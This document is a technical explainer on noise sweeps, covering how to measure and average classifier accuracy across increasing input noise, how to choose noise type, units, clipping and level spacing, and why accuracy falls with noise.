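# Measuring classifier accuracy under increasing input noise, and reading the average over noise levels

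## What a noise sweep measures

A noise sweep tests one trained classifier on the same inputs at a series of noise levels. The evaluator adds a little random noise to every input, counts how many inputs the classifier labels correctly, then repeats this with stronger noise, often for ten levels in all. The results form a curve of accuracy against noise, which published work often summarizes as the average accuracy over the noise levels. Engineers run these tests because a classifier trained on clean data may later receive input from a poor microphone, a camera in dim light or a weak radio link.

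### Classifiers, accuracy and chance

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the example of cat and dog pictures, where each picture is an instance, "cat" or "dog" is its label, and a learning algorithm builds the classifier from many such pairs. A noise sweep begins after training. It measures the classifier's accuracy on a test set, which is a collection of labelled inputs normally kept out of training. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, define accuracy as the proportion of correct predictions on the test data. A classifier that labels 930 of 1,000 test inputs correctly has an accuracy of 93%.

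Clean accuracy is the accuracy on the test inputs with no noise added. ("Clean" is a slightly generous word, since any photograph or recording already contains some noise from the device that made it.)

Accuracy should also be compared with chance level, which is the accuracy of guessing without looking at the input. For K equally frequent classes, chance level is 1/K. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) had people and neural networks sort images into 16 categories, so chance level was 1/16, or 6.25%. Giving the same answer every time also scores 1/K if the classes are equally frequent, and one of the networks nearly did this under strong noise, labelling almost every image "bottle".

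When the classes are not equally frequent, 1/K is the wrong floor. The right one is the majority-class baseline, the accuracy of always naming the most common class, which equals that class's share of the test set. *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions* (2026) includes a yes-or-no classifier for a red-pixel property of small images. About 27% of the images had the property, so answering "no" every time would score about 73%. The classifier's accuracy was 96.7% at the lightest noise listed and between 72.5% and 73.2% at the three heaviest levels. At those three levels it was about as accurate as a constant "no", though comparing it with a chance level of 50% would make it look partly effective.

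### Noise and its strength

The standard choice for a sweep is additive Gaussian noise. For every number in the input (each pixel of an image, each sample of a sound recording), the evaluator draws a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation sigma (σ) and adds it. The classifier receives x + ε instead of x, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²). The distribution is symmetric around zero, so the noise raises values as often as it lowers them. About two thirds of the draws lie within one σ of zero and about 95% within two. If an image's pixels run from 0 for black to 1 for white, σ = 0.1 moves most pixels by less than 0.1, and σ = 0.5 moves about a third of them by more than 0.5.

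The noise level is the strength of the added noise, here σ. At σ = 0 the input is unchanged.

Interpreting a value of σ requires knowing the units of the input. *Raw-Curve Quantum Fingerprints* (2026), a paper on identifying quantum devices from their measurements, multiplies σ by the standard deviation of each input feature in the training data, so σ = 1 means noise as large as the feature's own spread. Its sweep runs from σ = 0 to 10. *Feature-Adaptive Fusion in Hybrid Quantum-Classical Neural Networks for Robust Biomedical Image Classification* (2026) reports a sweep on pathology images that stops at σ = 0.03, but the σ values in the two papers should not be compared directly.

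People who work with sound and radio usually state the noise level as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the energy of the signal divided by the energy of the noise. They express it in decibels (dB), a logarithmic unit. Droppo and Acero, in *Environmental Robustness*, a handbook chapter on speech recognition, give the formula:

SNR in dB = 10 × log10(signal energy / noise energy)

At an SNR of 0 dB, the signal and the noise are equally strong. At 10 dB the signal has ten times the energy of the noise, at 20 dB a hundred times, and above 30 dB a recording sounds nearly free of noise. SNR falls as the noise level σ rises. Energy grows with the square of amplitude, so doubling σ lowers the SNR by about 6 dB.

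If σ is a fraction of the signal's typical (root-mean-square) amplitude, it converts directly to a signal-to-noise ratio. Noise at 0.01 of the amplitude has 1/10,000 of the signal's energy, which is a ratio of 40 dB; noise at 0.25 has 1/16 of the energy, which is about 12 dB. *Quantifying Quanvolutional Neural Networks Robustness for Speech in Healthcare Applications* (2026) gives the same two figures for its range of σ and describes them as mild to moderate environmental noise.

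### The steps of a sweep

With ten noise levels, the procedure is as follows.

1. Fix the trained model. Nothing about it changes from here on.
2. Run it on the test set as it stands and record the clean accuracy.
3. Add noise at level 1 to every test input, run the model again, and record the accuracy, a1.
4. Go back to the clean inputs, add noise at level 2, and record a2. Continue in the same way to level 10 and a10.
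5. Plot the ten accuracies against the noise level, with the clean accuracy at zero. This is the accuracy curve.
6. Compute the sweep average, (a1 + ... + a10)/10.

Step 1 holds the model and the test inputs constant, so a change in accuracy between levels can come only from the noise or from chance in the random draw. Step 4 starts from the clean inputs each time because noise added to already noisy inputs would accumulate, and the data would then be noisier than the labeled level.

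Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, follow the same order for their ImageNet-C benchmark. They take a trained classifier, measure its error on clean images, and then measure its error at each of five severity levels. A sweep does not need exactly ten levels. Geirhos and colleagues used up to eight per distortion, and Levene and Harris increased σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01.

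A noise sweep keeps the model fixed, but the model may or may not have been trained on noisy inputs. The pathology-image sweep used models trained only on clean images. In research on recognising the modulation of radio signals, the scheme by which a transmitter encodes data in a wave, models are usually trained on noisy signals. *Mixture-of-Experts Transformer for Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 63.74% over 20 noise levels from −20 to 18 dB, and its training signals came from those same 20 levels. Both are noise sweeps, but only the second tests a model on noise it was trained on, so a reader needs to know which kind of sweep a figure comes from.

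### Other things called noise

Machine learning has several other uses for the word "noise", and findings about them do not carry over to a sweep.

Label noise means wrong labels in the data, most often the training data. For example, a clear picture of a cat might be labeled "dog". Diochnos lists human error, ambiguity, faulty annotation pipelines and sensor failures among the causes. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) cites evidence that roughly 5% of labels in real-world datasets are wrong, and that even standard benchmarks contain such errors. A noise sweep disturbs the inputs but leaves the labels alone. Label errors in the test set can still affect its results. If 5% of the test labels are wrong, a classifier that is right about every input will score 95% before the evaluator adds any noise. Diochnos therefore distinguishes "risk",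 the error rate against the truth, from "disagreement rate", the error rate against labels that may be faulty.

Noise can also arise inside the network's computations. This is mainly a concern for networks built as physical devices, for example from lasers or memristors. In digital systems, noise enters mainly through the inputs, according to *General aspects of internal noise in spiking neural networks* (2026). In *Internal noise in deep neural networks*, Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova (2026) trained a small network to read handwritten digits, with a test accuracy of about 94%, and then added Gaussian noise of increasing intensity to the outputs of its hidden neurons. Accuracy barely changed at first, then fell to 31.6% at the strongest setting. When the noise was instead proportional to each neuron's output, accuracy at that setting was 47.8%. Plotted, these results look exactly like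 the accuracy curve of an input-noise sweep, but the images were clean throughout. The curves are therefore evidence about imperfect hardware and don't show how well the network would classify images taken in bad light.

Confusing random noise with adversarial perturbations has the worst consequences. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input computed to make a particular classifier fail. *Robustness Enhancement in Neural Networks with Alpha-Stable Training Noise* (2023) describes the usual method as optimising for the smallest change that produces a wrong prediction. Random noise is a corruption, like blur or fog, which means that nobody chose it to fool the classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as a classifier's expected accuracy, averaged over the corruptions it may meet, and adversarial robustness as its minimum accuracy under changes within a small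 size limit.

An image classifier's average accuracy under random noise can be high while its accuracy under worst-case perturbations is very low, and this is usual. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) starts from the observation that classifiers vulnerable to worst-case perturbations are relatively robust to random noise. A good result in a noise sweep is therefore no evidence that a classifier is safe against an attacker.

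### Three questions

People run noise sweeps to find out how accurate a classifier is on average under noise, how much accuracy it loses relative to clean inputs, or at what noise level it stops working. These are separate questions, and one set of measurements can show how much the answers differ.

Droppo and Acero report results for two speech recognisers on Aurora 2, a standard test in which a recogniser transcribes strings of spoken digits. The test uses noise recorded in places such as subways and exhibition halls rather than Gaussian noise. The score is word accuracy, which is the counterpart of a classifier's accuracy, and the sweep is calculated in the same way. One recogniser was trained only on clean speech, and the other on speech with similar noises mixed in.

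| Noise level (SNR) | Trained on clean speech | Trained on noisy speech |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.63% | 99.46% |
| 20 dB | 95.02% | 98.99% |
| 15 dB | 85.16% | 98.41% |
| 10 dB | 64.50% | 96.94% |
| 5 dB | 34.59% | 91.90% |
| 0 dB | 13.61% | 70.53% |
| −5 dB | 5.87% | 30.26% |
| Average, 20 to 0 dB | 58.58% | 91.36% |

The bottom row holds the answer to the question about average performance: 58.58% for one recogniser, 91.36% for the other.

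Calculating how much accuracy each recogniser loses also requires the top row, which gives accuracy on clean inputs. From clean accuracy to the average over noise levels, the recogniser trained on clean speech loses 41 percentage points and the other loses 8. Here the recogniser with the better average also loses less, but a classifier with a poor average can lose very little if its clean accuracy was already low. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that, on their main score, a classifier whose error rises gradually under corruption can rank below one whose error rises sharply, if the second has a much lower clean error. Levene and Harris include the comparison with clean inputs in the curve itself. They use a squared-error score instead of accuracy, and divide an upper estimate of the error at each σ by the error on clean inputs, so a value of 2 means twice the clean error.

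Finding where a classifier stops working requires choosing a failure threshold, the accuracy below which the classifier is unusable for a stated purpose. Suppose a telephone service needs 90% of words right. The recogniser trained on clean speech falls short at 15 dB, where it scores 85.16%, while the one trained on noisy speech meets the requirement until 0 dB. Reading down the columns gives these crossing levels, the lowest tested noise levels at which accuracy falls to or below the threshold. The 15 dB crossing level can't be calculated from the 58.58% average, because many different curves share that average, including some that never drop near zero.

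The sweep average describes only average performance, and only over the levels included in it. The Aurora 2 average covers five levels, and omits both the clean result and the one at −5 dB. Including the −5 dB result would lower the average for the recogniser trained on clean speech from 58.58% to 49.79%. Including the clean result instead would raise it to 65.42%. The average also weights every level equally, which matches real use only if the classifier will spend equal time at each.

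The choice of levels can affect comparisons between classifiers too. In the sweep on pathology images, EfficientNet-B0 was the most accurate on clean images and at the lowest noise level. The hybrid quantum-classical model that the paper proposes led at σ = 0.01 and 0.03, and ResNet-18, another standard network, led at 0.02. Some papers guard against this by reporting part of the range separately. *BR-FiLM* (Tahi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that its baseline radio classifier averages 61.79% over all 20 levels from −20 to 18 dB, and 37.12% over the levels at 0 dB and below.

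## Choosing the noise and spacing the ten levels

Two sweeps over ten levels of Gaussian noise can be very different tests. The evaluator has to choose the type of noise, the units of σ, whether to add the noise before or after normalising the input, and what to do with values that leave the valid range. These choices determine the curve of accuracy against noise level. The range, number and spacing of the levels determine which points on that curve are averaged, so changing them can change the average even when the curve stays the same.

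### Type of noise

Gaussian noise is the usual default, and it models the electronic noise in a sensor fairly well. Other types suit other faults. Shot noise occurs because light arrives as separate photons, and it is largest relative to the signal in dim scenes. Salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white and leaves the rest unchanged, much as bit errors in transmission do. Uniform noise adds a value drawn with equal probability from between −w and w, where w sets the width of the range.

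"Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1" is ambiguous for a colour image, because the evaluator may draw separate random values for red, green and blue, or draw one value per pixel and add it to all three. *Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) tested how well vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, reason about geometry and physics. It used one value per pixel to avoid creating coloured specks that a model might process as content. Averaging the three colour channels cuts the standard deviation of independent noise by a factor of √3 but leaves shared noise unchanged, so at equal σ, shared noise distorts the pattern of light and dark more.

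Robustness to one type of noise may not carry over to another, even when the two look alike. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, from scratch on distorted images, with one distortion per network. Wherever they had human scores, the networks beat people by a large margin on the distortion used in training. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored at about chance level on uniform noise, and vice versa, although people see little difference between the two. Training on more distortions did not help much. Networks trained on every other distortion scored 11 to 14% on the noise left out, where chance level was 6.25% and a network trained on that noise scored more than 70%.

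The result shows that a network can become very good at classifying images with one type of noise and still do very poorly on images with a similar type. It does not show how large the gap would be for a current model with far broader training, since those networks learned from about a fifth of the ImageNet photographs. A sweep over Gaussian noise supports claims only about Gaussian noise, so a claim about noise in general needs a separate sweep for each type the classifier is likely to encounter.

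### Units

Some image software stores pixels as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and some as fractions from 0 to 1. Jawaid and colleagues used σ = 15, 25 and 40 on the 0–255 scale, which correspond to 0.059, 0.098 and 0.157 on the 0–1 scale. The scales are easy to mix up, and the resulting noise either wipes out the image (σ = 15 on the 0–1 scale) or has no visible effect (σ = 0.1 on the 0–255 scale).

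The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) avoids the problem. It compares the noise with the largest value a pixel can take, whereas the ordinary signal-to-noise ratio compares it with the energy of the actual signal:

PSNR in dB = 10 × log10(peak² / mean squared error)

For pixels between 0 and 1, the peak is 1. Gaussian noise has a mean squared error of σ² if no pixel values are clipped, so the formula reduces to PSNR = −20 × log10(σ). Noise with σ = 0.1 therefore has a PSNR of 20 dB.

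In these units, the three levels in *Geometric Parrots* are 24.6, 20.2 and 16.1 dB. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) also tested vision-language models, with 49 kinds of image change that included Gaussian noise at σ = 0.02, 0.06 and 0.10. On a 0–1 scale, those levels are 34, 24.4 and 20 dB. A sweep from σ = 0.1 to σ = 1.0 would start at the benchmark's strongest Gaussian noise, the only level the two tests would share.

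### Clipping and normalisation

Adding noise pushes some pixels below 0 or above 1. The evaluator can clip them to the nearest valid value or pass them to the classifier unchanged. Clipping is the realistic choice for images because real cameras saturate, but it considerably weakens strong noise.

Clipping limits the error on a mid-grey pixel, which has a value of 0.5, to at most 0.5. At σ = 1.0, about 62% of the random draws reach that limit, and the pixel's PSNR is about 7.3 dB, compared with 0 dB from the formula for unclipped noise. At σ = 0.6 the PSNR is 8.3 dB, so raising σ from 0.6 to 1.0 lowers it by only 1 dB.

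Clipping also shifts the brightness of an image, because black pixels can only become lighter and white pixels can only become darker. At σ = 1.0, black pixels average about 0.32 and white pixels about 0.68, so the image loses nearly two thirds of its contrast. Low contrast therefore causes part of any fall in accuracy at the strongest noise levels.

Geirhos and colleagues dealt with this by converting each image to greyscale and reducing its contrast, so that all pixels lay between 0.35 and 0.65 before noise was added. Uniform noise up to a width of 0.35 then causes no clipping. At a width of 0.6, clipping affected 17.2% of pixels, and at 0.9 it affected 44.4%. The drawback is that their zero-noise images are grey and low-contrast, so a classifier's accuracy on them is not its clean accuracy on ordinary photographs.

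Most image classifiers normalise their input by subtracting a fixed mean from each pixel and dividing by a fixed standard deviation. Noise added after that step is in different units. If the standard deviation is 0.25, noise with σ = 0.1 added after normalisation is equivalent to noise with σ = 0.025 added before it, so it is four times (12 dB) weaker than noise with σ = 0.1 added before normalisation. Evaluators who add noise after normalisation also tend to skip clipping, since the limits are no longer 0 and 1, so the classifier receives values that no camera could produce.

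Some pipelines for sound and sensor data normalise each input using its own mean and standard deviation, so the order of normalising and adding noise matters for another reason. Suppose a recording has a standard deviation of 1 and the evaluator adds noise with σ = 1. If the noise is added first, normalisation divides everything by the total standard deviation of √2, and the signal reaches the classifier at 71% of its usual size. If the noise is added second, the signal keeps its size, but the input's standard deviation is 41% larger than that of any training input. The signal-to-noise ratio is 0 dB in both cases, but the classifier's accuracy may differ.

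Real-world noise enters an image before any processing, so evaluators should add noise before normalisation by default. Jawaid and colleagues used the strictest version of this method. They added noise to the image, clipped it, rounded it back to whole numbers and saved it as a new file without lossy compression, so every model received exactly the same pixels. Adding noise before normalisation is also the only option for a model that runs behind a company's interface, because the evaluator cannot access the normalisation step.

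### The lowest and highest levels

A typical accuracy curve starts flat, where the noise is too weak to affect accuracy, then falls, then levels off at chance or the majority-class baseline. If the sweep misses either flat part, the reader can't tell where the fall begins or whether it has finished.

A short pilot can find both ends of the noise range. The evaluator tests on a few hundred inputs that will not be in the final test, doubling σ each run. Starting at 0.01, seven runs reach 0.64, which covers PSNRs from 40 dB down to about 4 dB. The lowest level of the final sweep should be where accuracy is still close to clean accuracy, and the highest should be where accuracy first reaches the floor. Going further adds levels at which every classifier performs at chance. A pilot for a sweep that compares several classifiers should include all of them, since a range fitted to one can change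 which ranks first.

The noise sweep in *Geometric Parrots* stays near the flat start of the accuracy curve. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 64.1% on clean images and 65.5%, 64.7% and 64.0% at the three noise levels. The largest loss among the ten models was 6.1 points, for Claude Opus 5. Noise up to 16 dB therefore does little harm to the stronger models, but how much noise they would tolerate remains unknown. *Geometric Parrots* warns against reading the small differences as a precise measure of robustness.

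Jawaid and colleagues chose the narrow range deliberately. They wanted to know whether the models' reasoning errors came from images that were hard to see, so they needed noise that left the images legible. Before querying any model, they inspected all 136 combinations of noise level and question domain (counting the clean images as one level) and judged that in every one a person could still recover the information the question asked for.

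*SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) uses corruptions from ImageNet-C but leaves out severity 5, the strongest, because the damage often hides the object and people can't recognise it. The benchmark tests methods for editing a vision model's internal representation of an image, for instance to remove the trace of a corruption. For CLIP, one of the models tested, accuracy also fell most at severity 5.

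Excluding levels at which people can't recognise the object makes sense when testing whether an edit can restore the right answer, because there must be an answer to restore. In a noise sweep, however, it inflates the average by removing the worst score. It also assumes that a classifier can't succeed where people fail, but the specialised networks of 2018 did. It is better to keep these levels in the accuracy curve and mark them as unrecognisable to people. Readers can then see that failures there are unsurprising and that successes deserve a closer look, because the classifier may be using something other than the object, such as the background.

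### The number of levels

No number is standard. *VLM-RobustBench* has only three severities, while the radio studies described earlier used 20 noise levels.

Each level requires a full pass through the test set, so more levels can mean fewer inputs. Saxena and colleagues ran each model under 135 conditions per question set, and to keep the computation manageable they used only a fifth of the questions: 869 of 4,329 in MMBench, which depends heavily on seeing the image, and 532 of 2,658 in MMMU-Pro, which has harder reasoning questions. That is reasonable for a survey of many corruptions, but a sweep of one noise type over ten levels usually takes little enough compute to run on the whole test set.

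The gap between neighbouring levels limits how precisely a sweep can locate a failure. Ten levels spread evenly over 20 dB are 2.2 dB apart. If accuracy is above the failure threshold at one level and below it at the next, the crossing could be anywhere between them. If a classifier's accuracy collapses within 3 dB, only one or two levels will fall in that range, which is the most important part of the curve.

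### Spacing as a hidden weighting

The sweep average weights all levels equally, so each region of the curve counts in proportion to the number of levels in it. The table shows two ways to space ten levels between σ = 0.1 and σ = 1.0, with PSNRs calculated without accounting for clipping.

| Level | Equal steps in σ | PSNR (dB) | Equal steps in dB | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 20.0 | 0.10 | 20.0 |
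| 2 | 0.20 | 14.0 | 0.13 | 17.8 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 10.5 | 0.17 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 8.0 | 0.22 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 6.0 | 0.28 | 11.1 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 4.4 | 0.36 | 8.9 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 3.1 | 0.46 | 6.7 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 1.9 | 0.60 | 4.4 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.77 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.0 |

With equal steps in σ, the first step covers 6 dB, while the five levels from σ = 0.6 up all lie within the last 4.4 dB. Half of the weight in the average therefore falls on less than a quarter of the decibel range, where the noise is so strong that many classifiers perform at chance. With equal steps in decibels, only three levels lie in that region.

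Suppose a ten-class classifier scores 90% at every σ up to 0.25 and 10%, which is chance level, at every σ above it. Spacing the ten levels equally in σ puts two of them at or below 0.25, and the average accuracy is 26%. Spacing them equally in decibels over the same range puts four there, which raises the average to 42% with the same classifier and test set.

The spacing determines how much each part of the noise range counts in the average. Equal steps in σ weight every unit of σ equally, while equal steps in decibels weight each unit by 1/σ, so noise near 0.1 counts ten times as heavily as noise near 1.0. If the evaluator knows how often each noise level occurs in use, those frequencies should determine the weights. Otherwise, equal steps in decibels are the better default for most classifiers, because they put more levels where accuracy is still changing.

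Some well-known tests come close to this spacing. Geirhos and colleagues used noise widths of 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.35, 0.6 and 0.9, each 1.5 to 2 times the one before. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) measured the five severities of Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C at PSNRs of 24.5, 21.4, 18.4, 15.8 and 13.4 dB, in steps of 2.4 to 3.1 dB.

An evaluator who finds a steep fall between two levels may want to add levels there. This improves the curve but distorts the sweep average by giving the steep region more weight. The simplest remedy is to fix the ten levels in advance, compute the average from those alone, and use the extra levels only to locate the fall. Another is to report the area under the curve divided by the width of the range, which weights each level by the gap around it. Extra levels then don't overweight the steep region, but the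 result still depends on whether the horizontal axis shows σ or decibels.

A report can give all of this in one sentence, such as "Before normalisation, we added independent Gaussian noise to each colour channel of images with pixel values from 0 to 1, using ten values of σ from 0.02 to 0.64 in equal decibel steps, and clipped the result." Without these details, nobody can repeat the sweep or compare its average with another.

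### Noise strength and difficulty

Benchmarks often replace σ with severities numbered from 1 upwards, especially for corruptions such as blur or fog, which have no σ. Someone must then decide how strong each severity is, and Zhang and colleagues describe an unusually careful way to do it. They studied concept bottleneck models, which are image classifiers that first score a list of named concepts and then choose a label from those scores. They took four corruptions from ImageNet-C and built six of their own, including dead pixels, salt-and-pepper noise and blocked patches.

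They set the severities of the six new corruptions before testing any model, which prevents an evaluator from adjusting them until a favoured model looks good. On 500 images per dataset, they measured the PSNR between the clean and corrupted versions and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and equals 1 for identical images. They required the damage to grow with every step, from a PSNR near 25 dB at severity 1 to 12–14 dB at severity 5, where they also aimed for an SSIM of 0.30 to 0.40.

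On ImageNet, the new corruptions were close to the PSNR target at severity 5, at 11.4 to 12.8 dB, but their SSIMs varied much more. Dead pixels and missing rows and columns were within the target SSIM range, at 0.30 and 0.36, while salt-and-pepper noise was below it at 0.14 and a blocked patch was above it at 0.67. The corruptions taken from ImageNet-C also differ widely in PSNR, so the same severity level can mean very different amounts of distortion for different corruptions. JPEG compression at severity 5 had a PSNR of 24.7 dB, about the same as Gaussian noise at severity 1, while fog had a PSNR of 14.4 dB even at severity 1.

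Matching the PSNR would not make two corruptions equally hard for a classifier either. At severity 5, Gaussian noise at 13.4 dB left the three models with 5 to 9% accuracy on ImageNet, down from 70 to 76% on clean images. A blocked patch at 11.8 dB, the stronger corruption by PSNR, left them with 47 to 54%. This is easy to understand, since a patch destroys one region and leaves the rest perfect, while noise touches everything. But Gaussian noise also did more harm than salt-and-pepper noise, which was stronger by both measures, at 11.4 dB and an SSIM of 0.14. Here two types of noise differed in difficulty in the opposite direction to their measured strength. (All three models use the same CLIP image encoder, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three unrelated models would provide.)

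Within one corruption, a higher severity is not always harder. Saxena and colleagues tested whether the loss of accuracy grows with severity, using 42 corruptions at low, middle and high severity. For each model and corruption, they computed the loss at each severity and counted a violation if it was larger at low than at middle severity, or larger at middle than at high. The violation rate was 30.2% on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro.

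If severity had no bearing on accuracy, the violation rate would be 83%, because the three losses would fall in random order and five of the six possible orders are violations. The observed rates are lower, so severity is informative, if imperfect. Many of the violations may also be tiny. At low severity, roughly three quarters of the results on both question sets showed a loss of one point or less, and a single question in the MMMU-Pro sample is worth 0.19 points. Saxena and colleagues fixed the random seeds and argue that the violations therefore reflect true model behaviour. Fixed seeds make a result repeatable, but another sample of questions could still reverse a small difference. The paper is also inconsistent about whether a tie counts as a violation.

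Glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass by shuffling nearby pixels and blurring the result, did the most harm at its mildest setting. On MMBench it lowered the Qwen models' scores by an average of 7.0 points at low severity, 5.6 at middle and 4.1 at high. The InternVL models' scores fell by 9.8, 8.3 and 7.1 points. Across nine models, the mildest glass blur lowered scores by 8.1 points, while drastically darkening the image lowered them by 1.6. Saxena and colleagues suggest that rearranging pixels disrupts models that process an image in small patches. The only value listed in the benchmark's settings that changes with severity is the width of the blur, and a wider blur may smooth away the shuffled pixels that caused the errors.

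Additive noise has no such second ingredient, and the benchmark's results for shot noise follow the expected order. The Qwen models lost 0.6, 2.2 and 5.1 points as severity rose, and the InternVL models lost 3.3, 6.0 and 12.4. If accuracy rises clearly from one noise level to a stronger one, the first things to check are the scaling and clipping code and the number of test inputs.

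## Why accuracy falls as noise increases

Accuracy falls because noise pushes inputs across the boundary between labels. For a linear classifier with two classes, an exact formula gives the probability of a correct answer, and averaging it over a test set reproduces the main features of a real accuracy curve. Neural networks roughly follow the same formula under weak noise but depart from it under strong noise, where some give the same label to almost every input.

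### One input and a flat boundary

A linear classifier multiplies each number in the input x by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and picks its label from the sign of the total, w·x + b, where w is the list of weights. Inputs with a total of zero form a flat boundary between the two labels. Dividing the size of an input's total by ‖w‖, the length of w, gives the input's distance from the boundary. The margin, m, is this distance, counted as positive if the input is on the correct side and negative if it is on the wrong side.

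Adding Gaussian noise ε to the input changes the total by w·ε, so it shifts the margin by w·ε/‖w‖. This shift is a sum of independent normal draws, each multiplied by one component of the unit vector w/‖w‖. The squares of those components add up to 1, so the shift is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, regardless of the number of pixels. Noise with σ = 0.1 moves a million-pixel image towards or away from the boundary by about 0.1, the same as it would move a single-number input.

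The classifier is right whenever the margin plus the shift is above zero, which happens with probability

P(correct) = Φ(m/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below z. An input with m = 1 has a 97.7% chance of a correct label at σ = 0.5, 84.1% at σ = 1 and 69.1% at σ = 2. With still stronger noise, m/σ approaches zero and the probability approaches 50%.

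### From one input to the accuracy curve

Inputs in a test set have different margins, so the classifier's expected accuracy at each noise level is the average of Φ(m/σ) over all the inputs. The table shows a made-up test set with only three margins.

| σ | m = −0.5 (10% of inputs) | m = 0.5 (30%) | m = 2 (60%) | Whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| 0.25 | 2.3% | 97.7% | 100% | 89.5% |
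| 0.5 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 100% | 86.8% |
| 1 | 30.9% | 69.1% | 97.7% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 40.1% | 59.9% | 84.1% | 72.5% |
| 4 | 45.0% | 55.0% | 69.1% | 62.5% |
| 8 | 47.5% | 52.5% | 59.9% | 56.4% |

Accuracy on the inputs with m = −0.5 rises as the noise increases. The classifier always mislabels these inputs when they are clean, and noise sometimes pushes them across the decision boundary to the correct side. These answers are correct by luck, so the higher accuracy doesn't mean the classifier has improved.

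These lucky answers partly explain why the curve starts flat. Weak noise affects only the inputs closest to the boundary, moving some to the correct side and others to the wrong side. If the margins are spread smoothly around zero, the gains and losses nearly cancel, and the net loss at first grows with σ² rather than σ. If more inputs lie just on the wrong side than just on the correct side, accuracy rises slightly before it falls.

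Accuracy falls fastest when σ reaches the size of most inputs' margins. For a single input, doubling σ lowers Φ(m/σ) by at most 16 percentage points, so a two-class linear classifier can't lose more than that over any 6 dB of unclipped Gaussian noise. If accuracy falls faster, the classifier has a curved boundary or more than two classes.

Extra classes can make the fall much steeper because the input must stay on the right side of several boundaries at once. Suppose an input has ten boundaries around it, all at distance m and at right angles to one another. The probability of crossing none of them is Φ(m/σ)¹⁰. Doubling σ from m/2 to m lowers this probability from 79% to 18%.

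### Neural networks in many dimensions

A neural network's boundaries are curved, but the formula still works if they are nearly flat around each input. The margin of a correctly labelled input is then its distance to the nearest boundary, which is the length of the smallest adversarial change that alters its label.

This explains why random noise does so much less harm than an adversarial change of equal length. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of about 0.1 × √150,528, or 39, but it typically moves the image only about 0.1 towards or away from the boundary. The rest of the movement is parallel to the boundary. An adversarial change moves the image straight towards the boundary. If the boundary is 0.2 away, the noise leaves the label correct 97.7% of the time, while an adversarial change of length 0.2 is enough to alter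 the label. Spread evenly over the image, that change would alter each number by about 0.0005, or an eighth of one step on the 0–255 scale.

Fawzi proved that if the boundary is flat enough, the distance to it in a random direction is on the order of √d times the shortest distance, where d is the number of values in the input. The ratio has a wide range around √d because a random direction may run almost parallel to the boundary. Fawzi also tested a related prediction about adversarial changes restricted to a randomly chosen part of the input space. If only 1% of the dimensions are available, the smallest successful change should be ten times as long as the unrestricted one. Across four pairings of network and dataset, with 1,000 inputs each, the average length was within 10% of the prediction. However, 1% of the dimensions of an ImageNet image still leaves about 1,500 to search for an adversarial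 change, so this experiment didn't test fully random noise.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, came closer to a noise sweep. For 200 photographs, they increased the strength of random noise until 1.5% of the draws changed the label given by VGG-19, a 19-layer image network. One constant in their estimate, which they had fitted to a linear classifier of handwritten digits, also gave accurate predictions for VGG-19. The predictions were accurate for several kinds of uniform noise, from noise concentrated in a few pixels to noise spread over all pixels.

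They also replaced exact flatness with a weaker condition. Within some radius of the input, the boundary only has to lie between two parallel planes, at distances of (1 − γ)m and (1 + γ)m. If the noise stays within that radius, the probability of a correct label lies between Φ((1 − γ)m/σ) and Φ((1 + γ)m/σ). With γ = 0.1 and m = 2σ, these bounds are 96.4% and 98.6%, so a slightly uneven boundary barely changes the probability.

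### Where the approximation fails

The formula requires the boundary to be nearly flat over a very large region. In the example above, noise moves the image 39 units sideways, while the boundary is 0.2 away. Over a sideways distance L, a boundary with radius of curvature R bends by about L²/2R. To keep the bend below a tenth of the margin, R must be at least 38,000, or about 190,000 times the margin. For a single random direction, Fawzi's proof requires R to be at least 750,000 times the margin. The measured curvature met the proof's condition for a random subspace with a thousandth of the dimensions, which is a much easier case than a single direction. The formula may work better than the proof guarantees, because a boundary can bend towards the image in some directions and away from it in others, and these effects partly cancel.

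The experiments also cover only the beginning of the accuracy curve. Franceschi and colleagues stopped when 1.5% of noise draws changed the label, or 15% in a separate test with Gaussian noise, whereas a sweep often continues until most labels are wrong. Stronger noise moves inputs out of the flat region and towards places where several classes meet, and Fawzi's plots of network boundaries show sharp bends there.

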